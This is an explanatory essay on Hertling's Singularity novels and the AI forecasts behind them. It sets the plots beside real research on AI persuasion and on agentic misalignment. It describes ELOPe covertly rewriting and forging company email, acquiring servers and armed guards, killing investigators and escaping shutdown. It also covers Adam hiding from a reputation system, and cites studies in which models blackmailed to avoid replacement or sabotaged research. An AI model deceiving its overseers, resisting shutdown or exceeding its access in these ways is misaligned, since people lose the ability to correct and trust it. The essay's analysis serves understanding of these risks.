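# William Hertling's Singularity novels: Avogadro Corp, A.I. Apocalypse, The Last Firewall and The Turing Exception

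## William Hertling, the four novels and the forecasts behind them

William Hertling is an American programmer and novelist who wrote four technothrillers about artificial intelligence, the Singularity series, between 2011 and 2015. They follow people and machines from the accidental creation of the first AI to a war in the mid-2040s. According to his own biography, Hertling was born in Brooklyn, wired seven phone lines into an Apple //e to run an online chat system, took a graduate course in computer science at the University of Arizona, co-founded the security company Tripwire with his friend Gene Kim, and then worked at Hewlett-Packard, where he led social media strategy and developed web services. He still worked there when the first novels came out. He started writing after a friend's challenge in 2010, and outlined the first plot on what Danaylov (2014), in *William Hertling*, the page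 for a podcast interview, calls the proverbial paper napkin. Danaylov also mentions two books that had made an impression on him, Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* and *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil.

*Avogadro Corp* (December 2011) is set in 2015 at a company much like Google, where ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, begins rewriting staff email to secure its own survival. In *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), set in 2025, a teenager writes a computer virus for the Russian mob, and the virus evolves into a civilisation of AIs. *The Last Firewall* (August 2013) is set in 2035, when a powerful AI named Adam finds a way around the reputation scheme that keeps robots and humans in check, and a nineteen-year-old with an unusual neural implant opposes it. In *The Turing Exception* (March 2015), runaway nanotechnology destroys Miami, and an underground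 group of AIs called XOR concludes that humans and AIs cannot share the Earth.

Hertling never explicitly states the years in which the first three novels are set, but he gave them in a blog post titled *The Last Firewall*. Looking back on his book covers, he dated the publication of *A.I. Apocalypse* to March 2012, but the bookseller Biblio gives 24 May for the paperback. May is probably right, since a catalogue date is better evidence than a later recollection, though an ebook could have come out sooner.

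Sources give both 2043 and 2045 as the year of *The Turing Exception*. Hertling's announcement places each novel ten years after the last, which puts this one in 2045, but the announcement's plot summary begins in 2043. 33rd Square's *William Hertling's Singularity Series Continues With The Turing Exception* (2015) printed both years on one page. The programmer John Walker dates the story to 2045 in *The Turing Exception*, a review on his site Fourmilab. Most likely the Miami disaster happens in 2043 and the conflict with XOR reaches its climax two years later.

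### The vocabulary

The *Singularity* in the series title is the point when machine intelligence changes the world so much that people can no longer foresee or steer events. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is the classic statement of the idea. It predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

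*Strong AI* has had several meanings. In *Avogadro Corp science fiction is becoming science fact*, Hertling (2012) gives the one that matters for the novels, which is general-purpose, self-motivated, independently acting intelligence roughly equal to a human's. He chose the human level deliberately, because he thought a machine with the mind of a dog might make a good helper but would be unlikely to rebel.

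In a *hard takeoff*, an AI improves itself from human level to far beyond it within minutes, days or weeks. Writers on AI safety also call this a fast takeoff, or "FOOM". A *soft takeoff* is a gradual rise in AI capability over years or decades, as AIs improve, run faster and spread in many copies.

An *instrumental goal* is an aim such as survival or more computing power, which an AI may pursue because it helps to achieve almost any other aim. Hertling found the idea spelled out in *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI. A machine built only to play chess, for example, will play better with more computing power and cannot play at all if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to acquire computing power and to prevent anyone from switching it off. "Similar themes exist in all of my novels," Hertling noted, and he added a story from his day job. His team was building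 a web service to run other web services, and they needed something to test their software, deploy it and add servers when demand rose. The new service did all three jobs, so the logical solution was to have it test, deploy and scale itself, although nobody had set out to give a program control of its own resources.

### The 2012 forecast

Hertling's dates come from a spreadsheet that lists the processing power, memory, disk size and connection speed of computers he had owned, and projects each figure forward at its average yearly growth. His favourite success is streaming video. Hertling (2013), in *How to predict future*, recalled that people in the 1990s kept promising it would arrive the next year, while researchers worked on better compression. He ignored the compression research and asked when an ordinary connection would be fast enough. A minimal picture of 320 by 200 pixels, at one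 byte per pixel and 16 frames a second, requires about a million bytes a second. Compressed fivefold, it requires about 1.6 megabits a second. His trend line reached that speed in 2005, and YouTube arrived that February.

He also credits the spreadsheet with predicting Napster, the music-sharing service that appeared in 1999. The prediction is more impressive the earlier he made it, but his accounts of when he started the spreadsheet differ. The 2013 article says the mid-1990s, and the 2012 post says 1998. The spreadsheet also predicted that production of magnetic hard drives would end in 2016, but manufacturers still make them in 2026.

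In February 2012 Hertling explained how he applied the method to strong AI, asking when people would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain. He used three estimates of the power required, in instructions per second:

- **10¹⁴**, from Kurzweil, who took the computing needed to reproduce the brain's image processing in software and scaled it up by the weight of the brain tissue that does the job.
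- **10¹⁶**, a middle figure. Kurzweil's second estimate was really 10¹⁵ (10¹¹ neurons at 10⁴ instructions each), and Hertling raised it tenfold just to get a more middle-of-the-road prediction.
- **10¹⁸**, Hertling's own worst case, a brute-force simulation of 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ synapses, firing up to 10³ times a second.

The growth rate comes from two personal computer chips. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1996 ran at 541 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and its Core i7 3960X of 2011 at 177,730. That is a 328-fold increase in 15 years, and the fifteenth root of 328 is about 1.47, or growth of 47% a year. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes n years, where 1.47ⁿ = 100:

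n = log 100 / log 1.47 ≈ 2 / 0.167 ≈ 12 years

The last input is the number of computers available: 10,000 for a large organisation, 100 for a determined hobbyist, or a single machine. Dividing the brain estimate by this number gives the speed each computer must reach. In the middle case, the estimate is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, so each of 10,000 computers must run 10¹² per second, or a million MIPS. Hertling's projection puts a personal computer at about 833,000 MIPS in 2015, so it passes a million in 2016. Each step down or to the right in the table adds twelve years, because each machine must be a hundred times faster.

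| Computers available | 10¹⁴ per second | 10¹⁶ per second | 10¹⁸ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | already possible in 2012 | 2016 | 2028 |
| 100 | 2016 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 1 | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |

The first novel fits the top row closely, because ELOPe emerges in 2015 inside a company with a vast number of servers. The lower rows worried Hertling more. Once a hundred home computers were enough, he expected thousands of hobbyists to outdo a few research labs, as amateur contestants had outdone Netflix's own engineers in a public competition to improve its film recommendations. By 2052, he wrote, strong AI would be "an absolute certainty". His own post slightly weakens that claim by mentioning a still higher estimate of about 10¹⁹, which counts the brain's glial cells as well as its neurons. Another factor of ten adds six years.

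The arithmetic is sound, but it only predicts when the hardware will be available. To predict strong AI, Hertling also assumes that the software will follow once the hardware is powerful enough. He argues that an invention is impossible before the machines can support it and becomes inevitable once they are cheap, because so many people can then try. His example was the autopilot for small drones, which had gone from a $20,000 laboratory product to a $500 hobby kit.

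He defended this view in March 2012 at South by Southwest, the technology festival in Austin, where a fellow panelist objected that AI contains hard problems that each need talented researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Be afraid* (2012) reports that the novelist and roboticist Daniel Wilson made a related point there. He said that Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, came from many separate research efforts rather than a single breakthrough, so people would have time to deal with surprises. Hertling was less calm, telling the audience that cats have about a tenth of human brainpower, so a robotic cat walking down the street would mean human-level AI was about ten years away, and he would be taking his children to the hills.

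Even the hardware trend was faltering by then. When other writers told Hertling that processors were no longer speeding up as they used to, he checked and found growth of 53% a year from 2003 to 2008 but only 9% from 2008 to 2013. He then added together his laptop, phone and tablet, got 51%, and kept his forecast. This count is generous, because three devices do not make a faster computer unless something makes them work together. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predicted dates for the arrival of AI and found that the experts contradicted one another.

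The forecast in the top row of the table looks rather good given what had happened by the end of 2026. Large organisations with many thousands of processors have built general-purpose systems that write software, prove theorems and complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day. These systems mostly do jobs that people give them, so they fit the "general-purpose" part of Hertling's definition better than the "self-motivated" one.

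Hertling expected AI to come from simulating a brain, but companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text. The table leaves out the computing needed for training, which is far more than the finished system needs to run. The software also depended on new inventions, notably the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. More computing power then made that design much more capable, which supports Hertling's view. He had also guessed that by about 2025 home computers would match Watson's hardware and hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts would be working on an open-source equivalent. By that year people could run capable language models at home, but a few well-funded companies had trained most of them.

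### The exchange with Ramez Naam

Ramez Naam, who wrote the novel *Nexus*, challenged the idea in guest posts on Stross's blog in early 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he argued that a hard takeoff requires each AI to build a better one faster than the last, and that most interesting problems get harder too quickly for that. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself (the square root of 2 is 1.41). That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking. Multiplied together, they approach 2 raised to the power ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which is 2, so the successors would never be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

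Naam's use of the square is a guess, borrowed from computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods scale that badly. He accepted that a takeoff could happen if the difficulty rose linearly or nearly so. His other example is Intel, which employs tens of thousands of people and probably uses millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. That loop has run for decades, and each doubling still takes about the same time.

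Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed that there would be no hard takeoff and added his own reason, that testing takes time. In his example, the first AI runs on 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse, so one round of improvements takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. Running the tests in parallel would be faster, but an AI that fills 10,000 computers has nowhere to run extra copies.

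This last step is the weak one, because AI developers routinely try ideas on small models before they spend money on a large one. If a hundred tests could run at once, the 500 days would shrink to five. Hertling's calculation shows that self-improvement is slow when hardware is scarce and every test needs the full machine. It applies much less to an AI that can experiment with little computing power or gain access to more computers.

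Hertling then departed from Naam, arguing that an AI could overwhelm people without redesigning itself, because it can be copied. His example was chess. The world has perhaps a few thousand very strong human players, but millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. He expected strong AI to spread in the same way. He used the common version of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months and so grows about a hundredfold in ten years, rather than the twelve years in his own table. An AI that needs 10,000 computers at first would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Or it could stay on 10,000 computers and run up to 10,000 times faster. Within twenty years, he argued, one AI would become a civilisation of AIs that think faster than people and have different goals. Hertling expected the result to be unknowable and probably beyond human control, and he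 counted that as a Singularity even without an intelligence explosion.

Naam and Hertling disagreed partly about the word "Singularity". Naam agreed that human-level digital minds were possible and would be "a big deal", and he thought a supercomputer able to simulate a brain at full speed might be on sale by 2035 to 2040, but he would not call that a Singularity. They disagreed more sharply about whether anyone would build strong AI on purpose. Naam saw no known method, many ethical problems (such as whether switching it off would be murder) and, above all, no customers, since nobody wants a self-driving car that might refuse to go somewhere. Hertling answered that people had worked on flight for nearly a century before a suitable engine made it practical, and that ethical problems had not stopped people from building nuclear bombs.

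Hertling acknowledged that Naam might be right and that the Singularity might be a hundred years away instead of twenty or thirty. But he thought it was dangerous to be confident about that, because a society that believes the problem is remote will do little to make AI safe.

Naam guessed that customers would want an assistant that could carry out complex instructions but had no will of its own, which is a fair description of what AI companies have since tried to sell. Hertling doubted that this ability could be separated so neatly from having a will. He pointed out that a company automating its customer service wants software that pleases callers, holds down costs and finds its own way of doing both. Such software already needs goals, some drive to meet them and freedom to choose how.

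## Avogadro Corp: how an email assistant gains control of a company

ELOPe begins with much less freedom than that customer-service software. It extends AvoMail, Avogadro's email service, by suggesting better wording before a user presses send. David Ryan leads the project, which he created with Mike Williams. They use the kind of statistical text analysis that let Watson win *Jeopardy!*, but apply it to old email. AvoMail carries so much traffic that ELOPe can use a person's replies to many others to estimate which phrasing that person tends to agree to.

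In outline, ELOPe compares possible versions of a message and picks the one that maximises

P(desired outcome | wording, recipient)

which is the probability of the desired outcome, given this wording and this reader. In the product as the team designed it, the sender chooses the outcome. The trouble starts when David chooses it for everybody.

### The takeover

In early tests, according to the plot summary in Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*, the reworded messages persuade even members of the ELOPe team, who know that the software has improved them. But the analysis requires enormous computing power, and the team runs its pilot on the same servers as the live email service. Gary Mitchell, the vice president responsible for that service, needs the spare capacity to keep email running. He tells the team to cut the load or leave the servers. This check is sensible and it works, but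 it also gives David a motive to cheat, because the developers cannot make ELOPe faster before the deadline.

David realises that he has to persuade the people who control the servers, and that he already has a program for persuading people. In one night he gives ELOPe access to all of the company's internal email. Hertling (2014), in *the lost kickstarter campaign*, explains that the program now secretly modifies any message that mentions ELOPe to get a good result for the project. ELOPe therefore has the project's success as its goal, everybody's correspondence as information, and other people's messages as a means of acting. Code review fails as a check because one programmer can alter the whole company's email without a colleague approving the change, and senders and recipients have no reason to compare their copies.

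ELOPe first gains servers. 5,000 machines move over from other divisions, and experts in high-performance computing arrive to help optimise the code. The requests are innocuous, and managers approve each one through the normal process, but they rely on email to learn what their colleagues want, and ELOPe is rewriting that email.

Howitt's *Cyber Canon Book Review* (2019), written for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how ELOPe then reads employees' chat messages and social media feeds, listens to their phone calls, and persuades developers to connect it to more systems. One connection is an email-to-web bridge, a service that lets people use websites by sending email. Hertling borrowed the idea from an IBM research paper, and a working example had existed since 1998. The bridge may be more useful to ELOPe than the servers, because it lets a program that could only write messages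 fill in forms as well. Each developer who builds such a connection is doing a small favour for an apparent colleague, and nobody is responsible for checking the combined effect.

By this stage ELOPe also writes email in other people's names. In one example, a manager is about to go on holiday. ELOPe poses as the manager and emails a colleague to explain a decision and ask the colleague to handle any questions. Everyone else receives an announcement that names the colleague as the person to ask. Any employee suspicious enough to check will reach a real person who believes the story and confirms it.

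People who look too closely at the project lose access to their accounts or are sent on pointless errands. One of these takes Mike to Wisconsin, where he is out of contact just when David needs him, which finally makes him suspect that something is wrong. Portland Book Review's *Entertaining and Thrilling* says ELOPe's methods of protecting itself extend to "even murder". ELOPe also issues fake press releases that manipulate other firms and whole countries. Avogadro's rising revenue pays for more computing power and presumably gives executives little reason to investigate.

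ELOPe also orders major upgrades to Avogadro's floating data centres, which the staff can't explain, and has armed robots installed to guard them. Hertling based the data centres on a patent application that Google filed in 2007, which included machines for turning wave motion into electricity. The robots resemble the Foster-Miller Talon, a small armed vehicle on tank tracks. Piracy is a real danger to computers at sea, so it provides a plausible justification for the robots. But they also prevent people from walking up to the computers and switching them off, which is the simplest check on any computer.

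Gene Keyes, an elderly auditor who distrusts computers, discovers the scheme. He works among piles of printouts because "paper doesn't change". During the company's two-week holiday shutdown, he stays in the building alone, finds one discrepancy after another and collects the evidence for senior management. Most of his colleagues are better with computers, but they check ELOPe's work against records that ELOPe can edit.

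Avogadro's managers decide to shut down all of the company's servers, but this fails because ELOPe has already copied itself to machines they don't control.

### Survival as an instrumental goal

John Walker's review on Fourmilab leaves open whether ELOPe has become conscious. He points out that almost everybody would say Watson is not conscious, yet it wins at *Jeopardy!*. The plot requires neither consciousness nor malice. A program that ranks messages by their effect on the project will give a low rank to any message that leads to cancellation. David's goal counts only what happens to the project, so a colleague being deceived or killed does not in itself lower a message's rank.

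Hertling recognised the pattern when he read Barrat's book in early 2014, two years after his own novel came out. ELOPe is an easier case than Barrat's chess machine, which has to work out for itself that survival matters. David told ELOPe to make the project succeed, which was already close to telling it to stay running, because a cancelled project has failed.

The extra servers, the web bridge, the revenue and the armed barges, which David never mentioned, are better examples of instrumental goals in the novel. David also failed to distinguish the project from the program. ELOPe protects the version that is running. David wanted Avogadro to launch a good product, and the company could have done that even if it had switched off that version and written a more efficient one.

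### Whether wording can move a budget

Arto Bendiken, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2014, found the premise fairly credible at first but more ludicrous as the story went on. Hertling placed the biggest fictional element earlier in the story. His notes on the book's technology mark decision-making by email as "Real" and ELOPe's language optimisation as "Made Up".

He quoted an analysis by Jacob Perkins, the chief technology officer of Weotta, who divided ELOPe's task into identifying the topic of a message, learning which language had led to success, and writing the new text. Perkins thought the second part was by far the hardest because it would require huge amounts of hand-checked training data. People also differ, so ELOPe would need a separate language model for each group of similar people on each topic. With 1,000 topics and 50 groups per topic, that makes 50,000 models. Perkins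 noted that this explains why ELOPe needs so many servers.

A single large language model can now write about any topic for any reader, and researchers have built something close to the part that Perkins found hardest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

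In some of the tests, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The AI drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one the second model predicted would be most persuasive. ELOPe picks its wording in much the same way. The table shows the average gain from this method and several others.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
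|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructing the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the best predicted reply, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Picking the best predicted reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring, ELOPe's speciality, comes last. The researchers tried three ways of doing it, and none added more than one point. But their models had much less information than ELOPe. They had at most a person's starting opinion, a written explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, whereas ELOPe has years of correspondence that includes what worked on that person before. Such a record might help much more, but the experiment gives no particular reason to expect that.

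The overall effects were larger. The gains in the first row imply that a 200-word message with no conversation moved opinion by about seven points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. The AIs were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, but the claims then became less reliable. About 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive combination, compared with 16% on average. Lying did not seem to explain their success, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive.

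Seven points would not turn Gary Mitchell into a supporter, but they could tip a decision that was already close, and ELOPe can try thousands of people until it finds the ones who are nearly willing. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after the conversations. That decline would matter in politics, but in purchasing the servers will have arrived by then. Still, the participants were giving opinions in a paid survey, and the experiment did not measure decisions that people are held accountable for, such as a manager's decision to give up 5,000 servers.

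Better wording alone would probably win ELOPe some servers, but not control of the company. ELOPe gains most of its further control through impersonation, because employees who think an order comes from their boss do not need persuading. Impersonation is also the part of the plot best supported by real cases. Howitt writes that most security professionals have seen human attackers use all of ELOPe's techniques. How well impersonation works depends on how a company makes decisions. From 2003 to 2011 Hertling's colleagues all worked elsewhere, and he usually learned of decisions by email. Google employees who read the novel told him that they made far more decisions in person, which would have made ELOPe's takeover much harder.

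Persuasion also takes less computing power than Hertling imagined. The persuasive effect of an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about six points to nine when the researchers picked the replies predicted to be most persuasive. That made it at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because a version of GPT-4o scored its drafts. Even so, a modern ELOPe might never have used enough computing power to annoy Gary Mitchell.

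### From rewording to planning

ELOPe's ability to plan is harder to explain. It was designed to judge one message at a time by the response that message is likely to get. The email-to-web bridge becomes valuable only weeks after a developer agrees to build it. To ask for the bridge, ELOPe would have to start conversations as well as edit them, foresee what it could do with the finished tool, and give weight to results several steps away. David's overnight change gives it a long-term goal but not this foresight. A real program of that kind, built in 2011, would more likely have added praise of ELOPe to emails across the company.

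Modern language models make the jump less strange. Developers first train them to predict text, and the same models can then make plans and carry them out with software tools. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran simulations in which AIs handled email at fictional companies and learned that they were about to be replaced. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail to prevent it. This closely resembles the middle of Hertling's plot, in which an AI reads the office email, finds a threat to itself and uses what it has read against the person responsible.

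Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and barely covered work with software tools. In the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its training text about how AIs behave. Much of that probably came from science fiction, the genre *Avogadro Corp* belongs to, although the paper does not single out any book.

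This explanation differs from Barrat's. His machine resists shutdown because it works out that shutdown would defeat its goal, but a model continuing a familiar story could resist without that reasoning. The training experiments support the second explanation, at least in part. When Kutasov and colleagues trained an experimental model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

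They also averaged results across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on roughly 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%, but examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person with an ethical problem worked equally well. David went to the opposite extreme and gave ELOPe a goal without any reasons.

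Despite this improvement, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in newer models. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a research project it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so. The researchers deliberately searched for situations that would go wrong, so such figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. They also mention a real case in which an AI agent's contribution to a software project was rejected, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer responsible to pressure him into changing his mind.

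All this makes the individual moves in *Avogadro Corp* more believable than they were in 2011. An AI that began by predicting text can notice a threat in the email and find a way to stop it. But the simulations were short, and the least realistic thing about ELOPe is still that it keeps up a secret campaign across a whole company for weeks, making hardly any mistakes that anyone but Keyes can find.

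### The benign ending

After the failed shutdown, the team finds that ELOPe is still running and seems to be doing good, and they come to accept it. This outcome is plausible because ELOPe still depends on people for spare parts, new hardware and most of its electricity, and it knows better than anyone what they respond to. Even if ELOPe feels no kindness, making people better off is a sound way for it to stay in operation.

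This argument guarantees good behaviour only while the dependence lasts, and ELOPe has already begun to reduce it with self-powered barges and armed robots. The team's evidence is also poor. ELOPe has forged press releases and killed people, and much of what the team knows about its good works comes through channels it can edit. To be sure, they would need records it can't alter, such as Keyes's printouts.

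The characters also have little choice, because copies of ELOPe are beyond their reach. Portland Book Review complained that they react too mildly to what happens to them. This is most noticeable at the end, when they make peace with ELOPe, a murderer, because it has behaved well recently. ELOPe's existence is still a secret when the second novel opens ten years later, so the public has had no say in that decision.

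## The three sequels: an evolved virus, licensed AIs and a ban

When *A.I. Apocalypse* opens in 2025, ELOPe belongs to a separate company run by Mike Williams. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, doubtless with ELOPe's help, according to Fourmilab. ELOPe has its own data centres and has helped create the Mesh, a decentralised network of Avogadro routers that has largely replaced the internet. This secret arrangement with one friendly AI ends when a teenager in New York accidentally creates a very different kind of AI.

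### A.I. Apocalypse: the virus

Leon Tsarev is a high school student who hopes for a scholarship to study biology. His uncle Alexis maintains a botnet, a group of hijacked computers, for the Russian mob. The botnet has shrunk to 5,000 machines, and the mob has threatened to kill Alexis. A large man then stops Leon on his way home and tells him to be a good nephew. Leon understands how bacteria evolve but knows little about computer viruses.

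His virus, Phage, changes as it spreads. It also searches each computer it infects for useful algorithms and adds them to itself, much as bacteria pick up genes from other bacteria. Programmers have already tested these algorithms, so they have a good chance of working, whereas a random change to a program usually breaks it. The versions that spread fastest and defend themselves best displace the others.

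Alexis releases Phage while Leon sleeps. By the time he wakes up, it has taken over most of the world's connected devices, which now only run and transmit it. Phones, door locks, vehicles and payment systems stop working. New York starts to burn because the fire engines can't move, and billions of people may die if food deliveries don't resume. ELOPe's private network survives because ELOPe noticed the attack early, and strict firewalls protect some military networks.

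Phage takes servers because any version that leaves a processor free will lose it to a version that doesn't. It isn't hostile to people at this stage, and nobody has given it a goal, whereas ELOPe took servers because David Ryan had told it to make a project succeed. Natural selection can therefore make a program act as if survival and computing power were instrumental goals, long before it can plan.

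Once Phage has filled nearly every machine, one copy can grow only at the expense of others. Copies can do more together than alone, so selection favours clusters, the software equivalent of multicellular life. The clusters become intelligent, learn to communicate and form tribes. Each tribe has different algorithms, so they have a reason to trade. They have no courts to enforce a bargain, so they rely on reputation, and a tribe that cheats will struggle to find partners.

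Hertling wanted to start from the AIs and work out what culture would emerge among them. He explains in *The Last Firewall Minus Four Paragraphs* that he matched their history to that of biological life as closely as he could. He also mentions a real precedent for the stolen code. Two researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas had built Frankenstein, a virus that assembles itself from pieces of other programs. Frankenstein uses the pieces to build the same program in a new form that is harder for antivirus software to recognise, while Phage uses them to gain new abilities, which is much more difficult.

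Hertling considers it inevitable that AI will eventually evolve in this way, but concedes that it probably couldn't happen so quickly. Rough arithmetic supports his doubt about the speed. If Phage reproduced once a second, it would go through 86,400 generations in a day. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes take a little over three years to go through that many, and life on Earth took more than a billion years to get from single cells to animals. Most of Phage's intelligence would have to come from the code it steals, so the story is more believable if the computers of 2025 already contain programs that can do much of what a mind does.

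### The war and the shutdown

Leon and two classmates escape from the city in a solar-powered delivery drone. Meanwhile, Mike and ELOPe try to understand the new AIs, some of which take over humanoid robots. The two groups join forces and negotiate with the tribes. People want their infrastructure back, and the AIs depend on hardware and electricity that people maintain. But the tribes have no common government, so an agreement with one doesn't bind the others, and a hostile faction attacks.

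A reader on Goodreads calls the result the "12-minute World war". In Chicago, an AI called PA-60-41 shoots down a military attack with a rail gun, a weapon that fires projectiles electromagnetically. Hertling admits it is questionable why anyone would keep one downtown. ELOPe attacks the cooling tower of the Lakeside Technology data centre, which is a real building and was the largest data centre when Hertling wrote the book. Computers soon overheat without cooling, so destroying it can shut down an AI without controlling its software.

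The war ends when the human characters shut down the Mesh with a master password that works on every router. One password is enough because Avogadro has given routers away for years and is effectively the only supplier. The shutdown destroys the Phage civilisation, including the tribes that wanted peace, and apparently ELOPe too. The public remembers the aftermath as the Year of No Internet.

Hertling thought such a back door was feasible, but he left open how the signal would travel through the network. Each router would have to pass the command on before obeying it, or the routers further along would never receive it. The characters are also lucky that Phage hasn't already found the password, because it evolved by searching other people's software for anything useful.

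### The Last Firewall: licences and reputation

By 2035 AIs are back, and Mike and Leon run the Institute for Applied Ethics, which exists to keep the peace between AIs and humans. Every AI needs a licence, and the novels divide AIs into numbered classes by power. The strongest licensed AIs, those in Class IV, are about a thousand times more intelligent than a human. The Institute supervises them and gives them incentives to respect human values.

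It relies heavily on a reputation system, in which AIs gain or lose power according to how much others trust them. Warwick, who reviewed the novel on Mal Warwick on Books, reports one AI for every ten people. If that ratio holds worldwide, there are about 900 million AIs, too many for the Institute to inspect one by one. People would also struggle to judge a mind a thousand times more capable than their own, but another AI of the same class might be able to.

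The incentives are clever too, because an AI with almost any goal will want more computing power, and under this system it gets more by being trustworthy and useful. The desire that made ELOPe dangerous now gives AIs a reason to behave well. But the system rewards an AI for appearing trustworthy even if it isn't, and does little to restrain one that can get computing power some other way.

It also needs public support. AI drives 80% of the global economy and has ended poverty, but half the people are out of work and live on a guaranteed income. Most have accepted this arrangement, but the People's Party, led by an ambitious politician who opposes AI, has not and is taking its campaign from the legislature to the streets.

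Adam, an AI, escapes the system by cutting Tucson off from the global network. Other AIs can no longer observe his behaviour to judge it, and nobody can enforce a limit on his computing power because nobody can measure how much he uses. He becomes far more intelligent than any licensed AI. Meanwhile, nearly 700 people around the country are murdered through their neural implants, the brain chips that connect them to the network. Only Shizoko, a Class IV AI who specialises in network traffic, sees a connection between the deaths. The team that the Institute sends to investigate disappears.

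A more cautious system would lower the reputation of any AI that dropped out of sight. That might have exposed Adam sooner, though an AI of his ability could perhaps have faked a city's normal traffic.

In one scene, nineteen-year-old Catherine Matthews, known as Cat, fights a combat robot that attacks through her vision. She stops relying on her eyes, builds a three-dimensional model of the street from security cameras, and fires a guided rocket at the robot's calculated position. The robot then vanishes from her model and the rocket hits a neighbouring building. She makes the same mistake as the Institute, on a smaller scale, by trusting observations that her opponent can alter.

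Mike and Leon end up hiding from surveillance themselves. To reach Tucson unnoticed, they board an underground train that runs between Los Angeles and New York at up to 3,000 miles an hour. They plan to fake the passenger list and trigger an emergency stop in the Arizona desert.

Cat can fight Adam because of an implant that doctors gave her in infancy to stop life-threatening seizures, years before the public could buy one. She grew up able to manipulate the network and other people's implants. In the final battle her personality moves into the network, as Hertling mentions in a post about the book's cover, and she defeats Adam there, without a human body to slow her down. The Institute's rules have failed by this point, and humanity survives because Cat, who is also unlicensed, has acquired powers similar to Adam's.

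### The Turing Exception: Miami and the ban

Accounts of the fourth novel disagree about whether the United States banned powerful AI before or after the destruction of Miami. Fourmilab's review puts the ban first, as a reaction to Adam, and says Miami led to even tighter limits. But the *Books* page on Hertling's website describes humans and AIs coexisting under the reputation system in 2043 until Miami "changes everything", and his launch announcement gives the same sequence. Neither mentions the ban, though two readers on Goodreads place it after the disaster.

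The investor Brad Feld, who read the manuscript in December 2014, noted that the opening covers a few years very quickly. This probably explains the confusion, because the ban is already in force when the main action begins. Miami therefore comes first, then the ban, then XOR's decision, which the publisher's description dates to 2045.

Microscopic machines that copy themselves, a form of nanotechnology, overrun Miami. The US military destroys the city with a nuclear weapon to stop them, and millions of people die. Hertling calls the disaster a runaway event, while Americans in the novel call it the South Florida Terrorist Attack. One Goodreads reader describes it as an attack by AIs that had discovered a shutdown command in their own code.

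While writing the book, Hertling kept a spreadsheet on attacking nanotechnology with nuclear warheads. The difficulty is how fast nanomachines could multiply. For example, one gram that doubled every hour would become about 17 tonnes in a day and 280 million tonnes in two, given enough energy and material. A bomb that destroyed 99.9% of the machines would delay them by only ten hours, because ten doublings multiply the survivors by 1,024. The government therefore has to act almost at once and destroy nearly all of them.

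Afterwards the United States permits only weak AIs that obey human commands. China joins the ban because the Communist Party fears losing control, and AIs everywhere else may not exceed Class II. The ban freezes the powerful AIs on American computers, along with millions of uploaded people, who exist only as software. Many other people die when the economy, which depends heavily on AI, collapses as a result.

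One Goodreads reader found the politics less believable than the technology. The plot depends on the Supreme Court declaring a president unfit and removing them from office, which the Constitution doesn't allow.

Cat and Leon, now married with a daughter named Ada, have moved with Mike to Cortes Island in Canada, where AI is still legal. Cat smuggles copies of stranded AIs and uploaded people out of the United States and runs them on the island's servers.

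### XOR and the ending

XOR takes its name from "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true, because the group believes that Earth can have AIs or humans but not both. It constantly runs simulations to compare the AIs' chances with and without a war, and it has a reason to attack when

P(AIs survive | war) > P(AIs survive | no war)

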